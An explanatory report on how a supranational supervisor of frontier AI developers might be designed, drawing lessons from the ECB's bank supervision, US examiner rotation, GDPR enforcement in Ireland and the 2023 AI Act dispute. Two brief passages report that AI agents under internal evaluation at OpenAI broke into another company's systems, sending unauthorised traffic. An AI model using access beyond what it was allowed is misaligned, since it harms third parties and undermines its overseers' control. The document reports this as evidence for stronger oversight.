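# Designing a supranational regulator for frontier AI developers

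## What a supranational AI supervisor is and what it would be for

A supranational AI supervisor would be a public body with authority over the companies that train the most capable AI models. Its orders would bind those companies in several countries at once, without each government having to agree to each order. No existing body has all these powers. The nearest is the European Commission's AI Office, which since August 2026 has had the power to enforce the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The closest precedent is the European Central Bank (ECB), which took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities in November 2014.

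The idea of a supranational supervisor responds to a mismatch between where frontier AI developers are and where people use their models. These developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Bennett, in an essay on overseeing them, counts between three and six in the United States and puts the whole frontier in effectively two countries. People use the models all over the world, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that governments can regulate only inside their own borders.

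A country without a frontier developer has two poor options, which a memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes. It can adopt foreign systems and depend on whichever state controls them, and that state may restrict the service or withhold the best models. Or it can limit adoption and risk falling behind permanently. The memo favours a third option, in which mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own. With a shared supervisor, countries would instead pool authority over existing developers.

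### Supervision and rules

Supervision is continuing oversight of individual firms by officials who can look inside them and then choose what to require, whereas a rule fixes in advance what every firm must do. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, reduces supervision to two elements, information-gathering powers and discretionary authority. The information powers let officials read internal risk assessments, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level, without opening a formal investigation. Discretion lets them choose a response that fits what they find, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch or revoking a licence. The legal basis would be a ban on certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

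Suppose the law requires a test of every new model's hacking ability before release, and a developer's model passes. Under a pure rule, the developer has then met its obligation. A supervisor can also ask which version of the model the company tested, whether anyone on the safety team objected, and what the model had been doing on the company's own servers in the months before. These questions concern the company more than the product, which fits the view of Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

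Bennett, building on Wills, argues that the oversight should also be continuous and dedicated to each firm. Continuous oversight means a steady flow of information. Large US banks, for example, send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and officials also ask unscheduled questions and conduct occasional in-depth examinations. Dedicated oversight means that the same people follow the same company long enough to know it well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept teams of 15 to 20 staff on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Dedicated supervisors need not work in the company's offices. Some bank supervisors do, but British ones tend not to.

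Much of the case for bringing this approach to AI rests on timing. Developers concentrate their safety tests around releases, but a model can do damage earlier, while the company uses it for its own research. An inspection tied to the launch date would miss that. In July 2026, agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Bennett adds that firms learn to game any predictable form of reporting, and that so few developers work at the frontier that governments could afford a team for each.

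Bennett acknowledges weaknesses in the analogy. Only finance and nuclear power have this regime in full, and politics may explain that as much as good design does. Both industries also have agreed measures of risk, while there is no agreed way to measure how safe a frontier model is. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for flexible oversight over fixed rules. But without such a measure, an official with wide discretion is hard to hold to account and easier for a well-paid technical team to persuade.

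Wills also concedes that officials may use their discretion arbitrarily or grow deferential to firms that pay far better than the state does. Companies may not know what compliance requires, the supervisor's remit may gradually expand, and its files will attract hackers. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that governments should supervise only where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective outweighs the risk of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills thinks the case for supervising frontier developers meets all three conditions.

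None of this settles which level of government should supervise developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates three tasks: setting safety standards, giving regulators visibility into what developers do, and securing compliance. It suggests a supervisory authority as one way to secure compliance, but explicitly takes no position on which agency that should be.

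Supervision also requires more than the outside evaluators some developers have promised to admit. Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators the same access as an employee, using bank supervision as its model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things this plan lacks: pay that the bank cannot stop, a known sequence of steps from question to warning to order, and the power, as a last step, to freeze a product or block a dividend. Evaluators without these can inspect and warn, but the company still decides what to do.

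### One developer, three states

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has its headquarters, research staff and data centres in state A. Hospitals and businesses in states A, B and C all use its models. A's authority is Larkfield's home regulator, and those in B and C are host regulators. Officials from A can enter Larkfield's premises, while officials from B and C can only set conditions on what it sells locally. They learn about the training of its next model mostly from what Larkfield or A's regulator chooses to tell them.

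Now suppose the next model has a flaw, and fixing it would cost state A 100 in lost profits, wages and tax. Without the fix, the expected harm is 80 in each of the three states, or 240 in total. If A's regulator counts only effects in A, it compares 80 with 100 and allows the launch. Across all three states, the fix would prevent 240 of expected harm at a cost of 100, so it is clearly worth making. The 160 of harm in B and C is a spillover, the effect of one state's strictness or laxity on others. A's regulator is honest and competent and serves its own public, but its decision is still wrong for the three states together.

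Forbearance and capture are separate problems. If the harm in A rose to 120, its regulator should act even if it counted only the harm in A. Forbearance means knowing about the flaw and not acting, possibly for a respectable reason such as fear that an order would put the company out of business. The regulator is captured if it holds back because its officials have come to see the world as Larkfield does or hope to work there one day. The difference matters for design because a central body that counts the harm in all three states deals with the spillover, but Larkfield can still court its officials.

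### Four ways to divide the authority

Under *home-country control*, the developer's home country decides and other countries live with the result. Its decisions can be strict as well as lax. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its latest models offline to comply with export controls, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. Anthropic did not believe the restrictions were warranted. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was glad that US officials recognised the danger but called the move "strictly nationalist". Leading developers want control to stay centred in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role in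 it.

In a *network of national authorities*, each state keeps its own powers and the officials share what they know. European banking has used supervisory colleges, which bring together the national authorities responsible for parts of one cross-border bank. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) treats them as a case of soft law hardening into binding law, so a network need not stay informal. In its basic form, though, B would learn what A knows about Larkfield but could not make A act. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, still prefers this direction for AI. The internet developed through separate organisations for separate functions, joined by common standards, and Komaitis wants states to build expertise from the bottom up in the same way.

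A *standard-setting committee* writes common rules and leaves its members to apply them. An example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree minimum standards for banks. Under its *Charter*, the committee "does not possess any formal supranational authority" and its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus and usually meet three times a year. They commit to writing the standards into their own law and to taking part in reviews of how well they have done so. A Basel-style standard would matter to Larkfield once A had made it law and chosen to enforce it.

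A *supranational supervisor* gives orders to the firm itself, as the ECB does with large euro-area banks. The government of A may have a say in such a body, but Larkfield must comply whether or not A agrees with a decision.

The best-known international proposal of 2026 falls short of this last arrangement. In September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, by Komaitis's count. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The proposal does not give this institution power to command developers. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*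 (2026) points out that the call is also not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) lists neither the United States nor China among the signatories. In October, a letter from around 400 scientists proposed a body to set containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

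Governments can found international bodies quickly when they want to. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. But both bodies coordinate governments and cannot issue orders to an oil company or a bank, so they are much weaker evidence that governments would readily hand over power. Bennett sees significant advantages in a single global supervisor but thinks it unlikely because it would have no precedent. That objection is fair at the global level, though the euro area has created a regional supervisor for banks.

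### Three tests

Whether any of these arrangements would have stopped Larkfield's launch comes down to three questions:

- Can the body find out what it needs to know?
- Can it decide against a powerful state or a powerful firm?
- Does its decision bind where the developer works?

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control in similar terms, as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time. The cross-border case adds the question about territory. A body has to pass all three tests, because a supervisor with full information but no power to give orders could not delay Larkfield's launch.

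On information, Komaitis warns that few public institutions can test frontier models independently, so governments risk depending on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. A legal right of access helps, but regulators may still not understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's own engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Outsiders reading the same logs may be no faster. The test therefore covers skill and time as well as legal powers.

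The collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 shows why a supervisor's power to decide needs its own test. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had broad powers, used many of them and had voiced concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank failed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor must use its powers, not merely hold them. FINMA said afterwards that its toolkit needed strengthening, which suggests that it lacked powers as well as resolve, but one case is not enough to separate the two causes. A committee that works by consensus has a simpler problem, because a powerful member can block a decision by withholding its agreement.

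B and C have the most trouble with reach. A supervisor they set up without A could fine Larkfield for what it sells in their markets, or shut it out of them, but could not send an inspector into a data centre in A without permission from A or Larkfield. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits. Larkfield might then accept inspection in A so that it could sell in B and C. The threat of exclusion works only if B and C would go without the model, and Larkfield has some reason to doubt that they would, given the Uppsala memo's account of what a country loses by limiting adoption.

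## Why home regulators go easy on their own firms

Larkfield's home regulator let a flawed model launch because most of the harm fell in other states. A home regulator may also be lenient for other reasons. It may want to protect the jobs and tax revenue that a company brings. Its government may want a national champion, a domestic company large enough to compete with foreign rivals. Or the regulator may have too few trained people to find flaws. These problems need different remedies. Money and training could fix a staffing problem without any transfer of power, but they would not make officials in state A consider the harm in states B and C.

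All of these causes look from outside like a regulator that does little, so the best way to tell them apart is to see when the leniency grows or shrinks. If A's regulator is lenient because the harm falls abroad, it should be stricter about products that Larkfield sells mainly at home. If it is protecting jobs, it should soften in a recession and treat a large employer more gently than a small one, wherever the customers live. If it is favouring a national champion, it should give less help to a foreign-owned company with the same payroll. An understaffed regulator would be slow with everyone and would improve with better staff, but it would have no reason to react to the unemployment rate.

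### Europe's banks before 2012

*Europe's banking union at ten* (Véron, 2024), a book from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes how European governments and their banks had long helped each other. Banks lent to the state and to the companies and projects it favoured. Governments protected banks from foreign buyers and paid off the creditors of banks that failed. Véron uses the term "banking nationalism" for this inclination to protect and promote domestic banks.

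Market integration gave governments more reason to go easy on their own banks. From the late 1980s, EU law opened national banking markets to each other, but supervision stayed national. Banks expected a wave of cross-border mergers, and Bruegel's *Banking Nationalism and the European Crisis* (2013), the text of a speech by Véron, argues that authorities wanted their own banks to be the buyers. Many therefore welcomed domestic mergers and let banks borrow heavily to grow. In 1991, after the US savings and loan crisis, American officials warned a symposium in Berlin that European states might offer lax supervision to attract headquarters jobs.

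In 2007 Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), the Benelux group Fortis and Spain's Santander together bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Santander soon resold ABN AMRO's Italian subsidiary to Monte dei Paschi di Siena. Véron thinks authorities in Britain, Belgium and Italy gave these purchases far too little scrutiny, partly because they liked to see a local champion expand. The deals contributed to the downfall of RBS and Fortis in 2008 and of Monte dei Paschi in later years.

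The same rivalry helps explain why supervisors were slow to make banks admit losses. Suppose banks in two countries are both hiding bad loans. If one supervisor forces its bank to write them off, that bank looks weaker than its competitor, pays more to borrow and may become a takeover target. If both supervisors wait, neither bank falls behind and a market recovery might erase the losses, so each supervisor has a reason to wait even when it knows the losses are real.

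Bruegel claims that in most EU countries with large banking groups, supervisors knew of problems and kept quiet. Some banks collapsed shortly after passing the European stress tests of 2010 and 2011, which were meant to reveal such weaknesses. Denmark, by contrast, made creditors of two failed banks accept losses in 2011. Other Danish banks then complained that this put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

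By Véron's count, 12 of the 13 countries that used the euro when the crisis began had a highly public supervisory lapse over the next decade that ended in a taxpayer-funded rescue. The exception was Finland. It is hard to blame individual incompetence for failures in so many countries, but the pattern does not prove the supervisors' motive. Véron accepts that some kept quiet because they feared a panic. The capital rules were also too weak, so a bank could comply with them and still be fragile. Véron is also not a neutral historian, having published a blueprint for a European banking union in 2007.

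The better evidence for banking nationalism is that national authorities treated banks differently by nationality. They used their power to vet bank shareholders to block foreign buyers, well beyond what safety could justify. A shortage of staff cannot explain this, and fear of a panic hardly can. Epstein and Rhodes also find that banking protectionism remained strong among rich countries, above all in Western Europe.

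### Two examiners for the same bank

The United States offers a much cleaner test, because two regulators with different loyalties have taken turns supervising the same banks under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares their assessments.

Such comparisons are usually difficult because banks can choose their regulator. If weak banks choose lenient regulators, their troubles may have nothing to do with the leniency. A 1994 law made it possible to avoid this problem for banks chartered by individual US states. To spare these banks two examinations in the same year, it let state and federal examiners alternate, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. The federal examiner came from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The timetable did not depend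 on a bank's health, so neither state nor federal examiners should have consistently seen the same bank in worse condition than the other did.

Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which combines six components, including capital, earnings and management. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners rated the same bank worse than state examiners did, on average by about a third of the normal variation in a single bank's rating over time. The gap was widest for the management component, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

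The April 2013 version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues breaks down the changes in ratings:

| Change in rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The paper's summary says that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The combined ratio is somewhat lower, at about 1.6 to 1, but the ratio was 2.7 to 1 at banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System. State examiners also reversed some of the federal downgrades by upgrading more often.

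When federal examiners were in charge, the banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, but their lending growth did not slow. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. If banks prepared for the stricter examiner in this way, the ratings understate the difference in strictness.

State regulators rejected an early draft of the study. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, wrote to the researchers that state and federal examiners share information and often settle a rating together, whoever leads the visit. That may well be true, but cooperation would tend to pull the ratings closer, so it does little to explain a persistent gap. CSBS's stronger objection was that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate, and that state officials may understand local conditions better. It also pointed out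 that the largest banks, which federal agencies supervised, had needed extraordinary help from taxpayers.

Agarwal and colleagues found that when federal examiners had rated a bank more harshly than state examiners had, the bank was more likely to fall into severe distress later. A one-standard-deviation wider gap between the ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress. The pattern held after controlling for the bank's earlier ratings and for banks that were hard to rate. States with softer examiners also had more bank failures. These are correlations, and the best number of troubled banks is not zero, but the findings make it less likely that the federal examiners were harsh without good reason.

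#### What explained the gap

State bank examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate made them about 50% more lenient relative to federal examiners, the largest effect among the explanations tested. A one-standard-deviation fall in house price growth made them about 20% more lenient. They were also more lenient with larger banks, which employ more people and lend more, but are also harder to understand and pay higher fees to state regulators. This is roughly what one would expect if officials worry about local jobs and credit.

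States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, also came closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the assets under supervision made no measurable difference. A government that wants stricter supervision may therefore gain more from improving its examiners' training and experience than from adding examiners.

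Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, or for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. But their January 2012 draft had listed capture by the industry among the explanations, so this conclusion is somewhat less secure than the finding on unemployment.

The study provides less evidence about harm to outsiders. When a state bank fails, a national deposit insurance fund, which banks all over the country pay into, can cover some of the losses, so state examiners do not bear the full cost of their mistakes. That might account for part of the average gap. But it applied in every state and every year, so it cannot explain why leniency rose with local unemployment. The study also does not test whether regulators are lenient toward national champions, because most of these banks were small. In early 1996 the average bank had assets of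 $95 million or $160 million, depending on its type.

Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks in every round. Once they alternated, ratings became more lenient than at similar banks whose supervision had not changed. This is relevant to any plan for sharing authority because a strict regulator can lose influence by sharing a bank with a softer one, even if its own standards stay the same. For the European bank supervisor then under discussion, Agarwal and colleagues recommended triggers that would let the more distant authority step in, especially in hard times and at large banks.

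*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a later study of strict supervision during the 2008 financial crisis, uses the same rotation and builds on the finding that state examiners are lenient.

### Ireland and the one-stop-shop

In data protection, one country's leniency can affect the whole EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives a company that handles personal data in several member states one lead regulator, the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Under this "one-stop-shop" arrangement, Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for most of the big US platforms because their European headquarters are there.

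The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together. The board settles the disputed points by a binding vote, and the lead authority must follow the result in its final decision.

In 2021 the board made Ireland raise a fine on WhatsApp from about €30 million to €225 million, a 7.5-fold increase according to Barczentewicz's *The Digital Omnibus Won't Work Without Enforcement Reform*. In 2023 it overruled Ireland again, over the transfer of Facebook users' data to the United States. Ireland's draft decision ordered Meta to suspend the transfers but proposed no fine. After the board's decision, Meta had to pay €1.2 billion.

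Campaigners see these cases as part of a pattern. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb, who says the Irish authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. Schrems is an opponent of the authority, and noyb regularly brings complaints itself. Irish law also treats a complaint as withdrawn once the authority has brokered a settlement, so a low rate of formal decisions does not measure how many people got what they asked for.

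In the Meta transfer case, the Irish authority argued that suspending the transfers dealt with the breach and that adding a fine would be disproportionate. When the board ordered it to extend its investigations to matters it had not examined, the authority went to court, arguing that the board had no power to give such orders to an independent authority. The EU's General Court sided with the board.

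Ireland fits three of the explanations. It has little more than 1% of the EU's population, so nearly everyone whose data is at stake lives elsewhere. The platforms provide jobs and tax revenue in Ireland. Zenner and Koomen also report criticism that the authority has too few resources. The national-champion explanation fits worst, since the companies are American. The two overruled drafts don't help us distinguish between the other three, because each would lead us to expect a low fine. Comparing how the authority treats the platforms with how it treats Irish organisations in similar cases would tell us more.

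Staffing and enforcement habits also vary across the rest of the EU. In 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. These counts are crude because they mix small fines with large ones and big countries with small ones. A more useful example is Italy's 2023 emergency order against ChatGPT, which Italy could issue alone because OpenAI then had no EU headquarters and so no lead authority. OpenAI has since set up its European base in Dublin, which makes the Irish authority its lead regulator.

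Barczentewicz argues instead that data protection authorities are too strict, because the law gives them one goal, privacy, and no firm duty to weigh innovation, security or free expression against it. An authority that tries to be proportionate, as he thinks Ireland's did, risks being overruled by its peers. He points out that the board is also hard to hold to account. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision in 2021, and the EU's top court ruled only in February 2026 that the company was entitled to do so. The court has yet to decide whether the higher fine was right.

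Like the objection from the US state supervisors, this is a fair warning about how to read the evidence. The WhatsApp case shows that Ireland was more lenient than the board, and the board may still have been too harsh. But a low Irish fine would be right for Europe only if Ireland gave full weight to people in other countries, and the one-stop-shop gives it little reason to do so when it keeps most of the benefits of hosting the company.

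### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

European governments have shown that they will protect a domestic AI company. In November 2023 the EU was close to agreeing the AI Act when France, Germany and Italy objected to its planned rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that power products such as ChatGPT. In a joint paper they proposed that developers instead follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, initially with no penalties for breaches. They argued that the danger comes mostly from how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses.

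Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old, was the French developer with the most at stake. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also argued for regulating products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and Mistral shareholder, campaigned against the rules. Germany had its own developer to consider, Aleph Alpha. The worry was that detailed duties would burden these small companies more than their American rivals, which could afford large compliance departments.

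The final text kept binding rules but narrowed the scope of the heaviest ones. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, far more than Mistral had needed for its models at the time. The text also kept codes of practice, as a way for companies to show that they comply with the law.

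Concern for national champions explains this episode better than the other causes. Governments were still writing the rules, so a lack of staff was not the issue, and Mistral was too young to matter much as an employer or taxpayer. The timing also fits, because in December 2022, before Mistral existed, EU governments had agreed a negotiating position that would have extended some of the Act's high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. A few days after the final deal, Macron complained that British developers would face no such rules and that Europe was already far behind the United States and China.

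But ChatGPT's worldwide success in the meantime had also given every government reason to reconsider the possible downsides of such rules. The view that the law should regulate uses of AI also has serious supporters with no financial stake in an AI company. The dispute is therefore good evidence that governments consider a home developer's interests when they write rules, but weaker evidence of how their regulators would treat that developer afterwards.

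The EU AI Act gives enforcement against general-purpose models to the European Commission, not national authorities, so there is little opportunity to see whether home regulators would go easy on their own AI firms. Governments can still press the Commission, however. Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission has reason to go easy on national champions when it needs their governments' support for new laws or the EU budget. They also report that national governments have resisted proposals for a standalone EU regulator, and that Ireland wants to protect its position as host to most of the US platforms.

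## How the euro area's single bank supervisor works

In June 2012 the governments of the euro area agreed to hand over bank supervision, which many of them had used to protect their own banks. By then, protecting the banks had become dangerous to the governments. Early in the financial crisis they routinely rescued failing banks, and Ireland went furthest. In September 2008 it guaranteed all bank deposits and almost all bank debt, mistakenly believing its banks were solvent. Two years later, the cost of rescuing them forced Ireland to ask for international help.

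By early 2012, Véron recounts, nearly all policymakers thought a vicious circle between weak banks and weak governments was driving the crisis. When a country's banks looked weak, investors expected the state to pay for a rescue and charged it more to borrow. The state then pressed its banks to buy its bonds, so any new doubt about the state's credit made the banks look weaker still. In 2011 the trouble spread from small countries to Spain, Italy and, for a few weeks, France.

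### The bargain of June 2012

A shared fund, the European Stability Mechanism, could break the circle by putting capital directly into weak banks, so that their home state would not have to borrow the money. Germany had always refused to allow this. On 26 June 2012 the finance ministers of Germany, France, Italy and Spain met secretly in a hotel at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport. Wolfgang Schäuble, the German minister, offered to let the fund recapitalise Spanish banks if the euro area created a genuine European supervisor. He had good reason to expect France to refuse, because most senior French officials regarded bank supervision as an instrument of national sovereignty. But Emmanuel Macron, then an adviser to the French president, accepted at once. The group kept deposit insurance off the agenda, partly because it was sensitive in Germany.

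At a summit two days later, national leaders argued over whether the fund could help banks before the supervisor was ready. A draft promised "interim solutions" that would have allowed this. The leaders of Finland, the Netherlands and Germany opposed it, and the final text said only that the fund "could" recapitalise banks once an effective supervisor existed. In the end, governments gave up control of bank supervision, and Germany's restrictive view of the fund prevailed. Véron argues that the promise of a supervisor still helped the ECB take the action that calmed markets that summer.

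Macron also proposed the legal route, Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This clause, which dates back to the Maastricht Treaty, allows EU governments to give the ECB "specific tasks" in bank supervision if they all agree. They could therefore act without a new treaty, which every member state would have had to ratify. But the clause allowed only the ECB to host the supervisor, and Germany's central bank had long objected that supervising banks would compromise monetary policy. The governments adopted the founding law in October 2013, and the ECB took over supervision in November 2014.

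### Which banks the ECB supervises

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) created the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), in which the ECB and national authorities share the work. The ECB directly supervises banks that count as "significant". A bank normally does so if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its home country's GDP and are at least €5 billion.
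- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.
- It has requested or received direct aid from the shared European rescue funds.
- The ECB decides that it matters enough to a national economy, or has enough cross-border business.

The ECB can also take over the supervision of any smaller bank if it thinks this is necessary for consistently high standards, so a bank cannot be sure of avoiding ECB supervision by keeping its assets just below the €30 billion threshold. The ECB first used this power to supervise the European holding company of Revolut, a financial app. According to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025), the company's assets have since grown past 20% of the GDP of Lithuania, where it is based, and it now qualifies for ECB supervision automatically.

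Since January 2026 the ECB has directly supervised 112 banking groups, which contain 820 institutions. Of the 111 groups in the ECB's *Supervisory Banking Statistics, Fourth quarter 2025* (2026), 17 had assets below €30 billion, 23 had more than €200 billion, and another seven were on the list of global systemically important banks. In its annual report on supervision, the ECB (2026) puts the assets of 14 subsidiaries of non-EU banks at €1.9 trillion, or 7% of the total under its supervision, which implies a total of roughly €27 trillion.

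The ECB employs well over a thousand people in supervision, in addition to the staff of the national authorities. The ECB's supervisory work cost €689.8 million in 2025, which the banks paid through fees. About half went on direct supervision of the significant banks, or about €3 million per banking group. The rest paid mainly for specialists and for work that covers many banks at once.

### The 2014 balance-sheet review

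Before taking over, the ECB examined 130 banks in two stages. National supervisors had spent years helping banks delay admitting losses, so the ECB could not rely on their files alone. First, teams of national supervisors and private auditors, following the ECB's method, checked samples of loans and other assets to see whether the banks had valued them correctly at the end of 2013. Then a stress test estimated how much capital each bank would have left after three more years if the economy developed as expected, and if it went into a severe recession.

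A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before depositors and other creditors do. The ECB compared it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank passed if its capital was at least 8% of that total in the expected scenario and 5.5% in the recession scenario. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €4.5 billion of capital left after the recession would have a ratio of 4.5%, leaving it €1 billion short.

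In October 2014, the ECB reported that 25 of the 130 banks were short of capital, by about €25 billion in total. Twelve of them had already raised enough during the year to close the gap. The reviewers also reduced the value of the banks' assets by about €48 billion and classified another €136 billion of loans as non-performing, meaning the borrowers were unlikely to repay in full or were far behind on payments. The largest shortfall was at Monte dei Paschi di Siena, one of the buyers in the ABN AMRO deals.

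### Joint teams and the annual review

Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team, with a leader from the ECB and members from the ECB and the national authorities. The regulation allows the ECB to ask for team members from other countries, so that supervisors can check one another's work. A cross-border group has a single team, so when Bulgaria joined the system in 2020, its supervisors joined the existing teams for the Belgian, Greek and Italian groups that owned three Bulgarian banks.

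The Council of the European Union gave the ECB the power to demand documents and explanations from a bank, its staff and its contractors, none of whom can refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. ECB inspectors can enter a bank's premises without warning the bank, but the ECB must notify the national authority first. If the bank resists, the national authority must help the inspectors get in.

Some countries require a judge's permission for such an inspection. The judge may check that the ECB's order is authentic and that any use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the ECB's file. Only the EU's courts can rule on whether the ECB's decision was lawful. Under rules like these, a central team that included officials from states B and C could enter Larkfield's premises in A.

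In 2025 the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections and 77 investigations of banks' internal models, the formulas banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Banks triggered more than 90% of the model investigations, because they must ask for approval before introducing a model or changing it substantially. The investigations averaged 16 findings each, almost half of them severe. Requiring approval for changes gives supervisors a regular reason to look closely at complicated systems that they might otherwise not examine.

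The team brings this evidence together in an annual review of the bank's business model, its governance and the risks to its capital and cash. The ECB scores the bank from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) and usually orders it to hold more capital than the general rules require. In 2025 the average score was 2.5, and the median extra requirement was 2.3% of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with €100 billion of such assets, that means €2.3 billion. The ECB also uses stress tests to set a further, non-binding capital target, which averaged 1.1%. With these tools, a supervisor can respond to weak management or risky plans even when the bank has broken no rule.

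### From a letter to the loss of a licence

Supervisors usually begin with a letter that lists problems and sets deadlines for fixing them. Some of the measures in the letter are recommendations, while others are binding. If the bank does not act, the ECB can order it to hold more capital or cash, give up risky business, stop paying dividends or remove unsuitable directors. It can also impose a penalty that grows each day until the bank complies, or a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover for a past breach. As a last step, it can withdraw the bank's licence.

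The ECB used the early steps in a case that ended in 2025. It had ordered a bank to improve how it identified climate-related risks, with a deadline in 2024. The bank missed the deadline, penalties built up, and the ECB set the final amount at €187,650. It also fined five other banks a total of €8.6 million in 2025. These sums are small for large banks, and probably matter less than the ECB's power to raise capital requirements or refuse approvals. Significant banks proposed 1,672 senior appointments to the ECB in 2025. In 30 cases the bank withdrew its candidate after the ECB raised concerns, so the ECB did not have to issue a refusal.

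The ECB did not judge any significant bank to be failing in 2025. Smaller banks lost eight licences, though not necessarily as punishment, because a bank that merges or closes also gives up its licence.

### One decision from draft to appeal

Suppose a joint team thinks a bank has set aside too little money for bad property loans and wants to order it to hold more capital. The team drafts a decision, and the bank normally gets about two weeks to comment. The draft then goes to the Supervisory Board, which has a Chair, a Vice-Chair, four other ECB representatives and one voting member for each participating country. With 21 countries, there are 27 votes. All votes have equal weight, so Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the Chair decides if the vote is tied.

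National authorities together hold 21 of the 27 votes, but the bank's home authority has only one. It can argue against the order and look for allies, but it cannot block it alone. The law requires all members to act in the interest of the EU as a whole, although national members still work for their home authorities. The Chair is more independent of any one government. According to the European Parliament's *Prudential supervision of credit institutions*, the ECB proposes a candidate, the Parliament must approve, and the EU's governments appoint the Chair for a single term of at most five years.

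The Supervisory Board takes most of its decisions in writing, and members normally have at least five working days to respond. Any three voting members can insist on discussing a case at a meeting instead.

After the board votes, its draft decision goes to the ECB's Governing Council, because the treaties reserve final decisions for that body. The Council, which also sets interest rates, is made up of the ECB's six executive directors and the heads of the euro area's national central banks. EU lawmakers devised the non-objection procedure, described in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision, Volume 2*, so that the Council would not have to debate every bank. Under this procedure, a draft takes effect unless the Council objects, normally within ten working days. A single opponent therefore has to win over enough of the Council to stop a draft, whereas a member of the Basel Committee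 could block one alone.

Even this procedure would be too slow for routine matters. The ECB took 2,549 decisions about individual institutions in 2025. Its managers adopted 1,395 of them under delegated powers, and the other 1,154 went through the non-objection procedure. Almost half of the decisions concerned the suitability of bank managers and directors, and only 4% came from the annual review.

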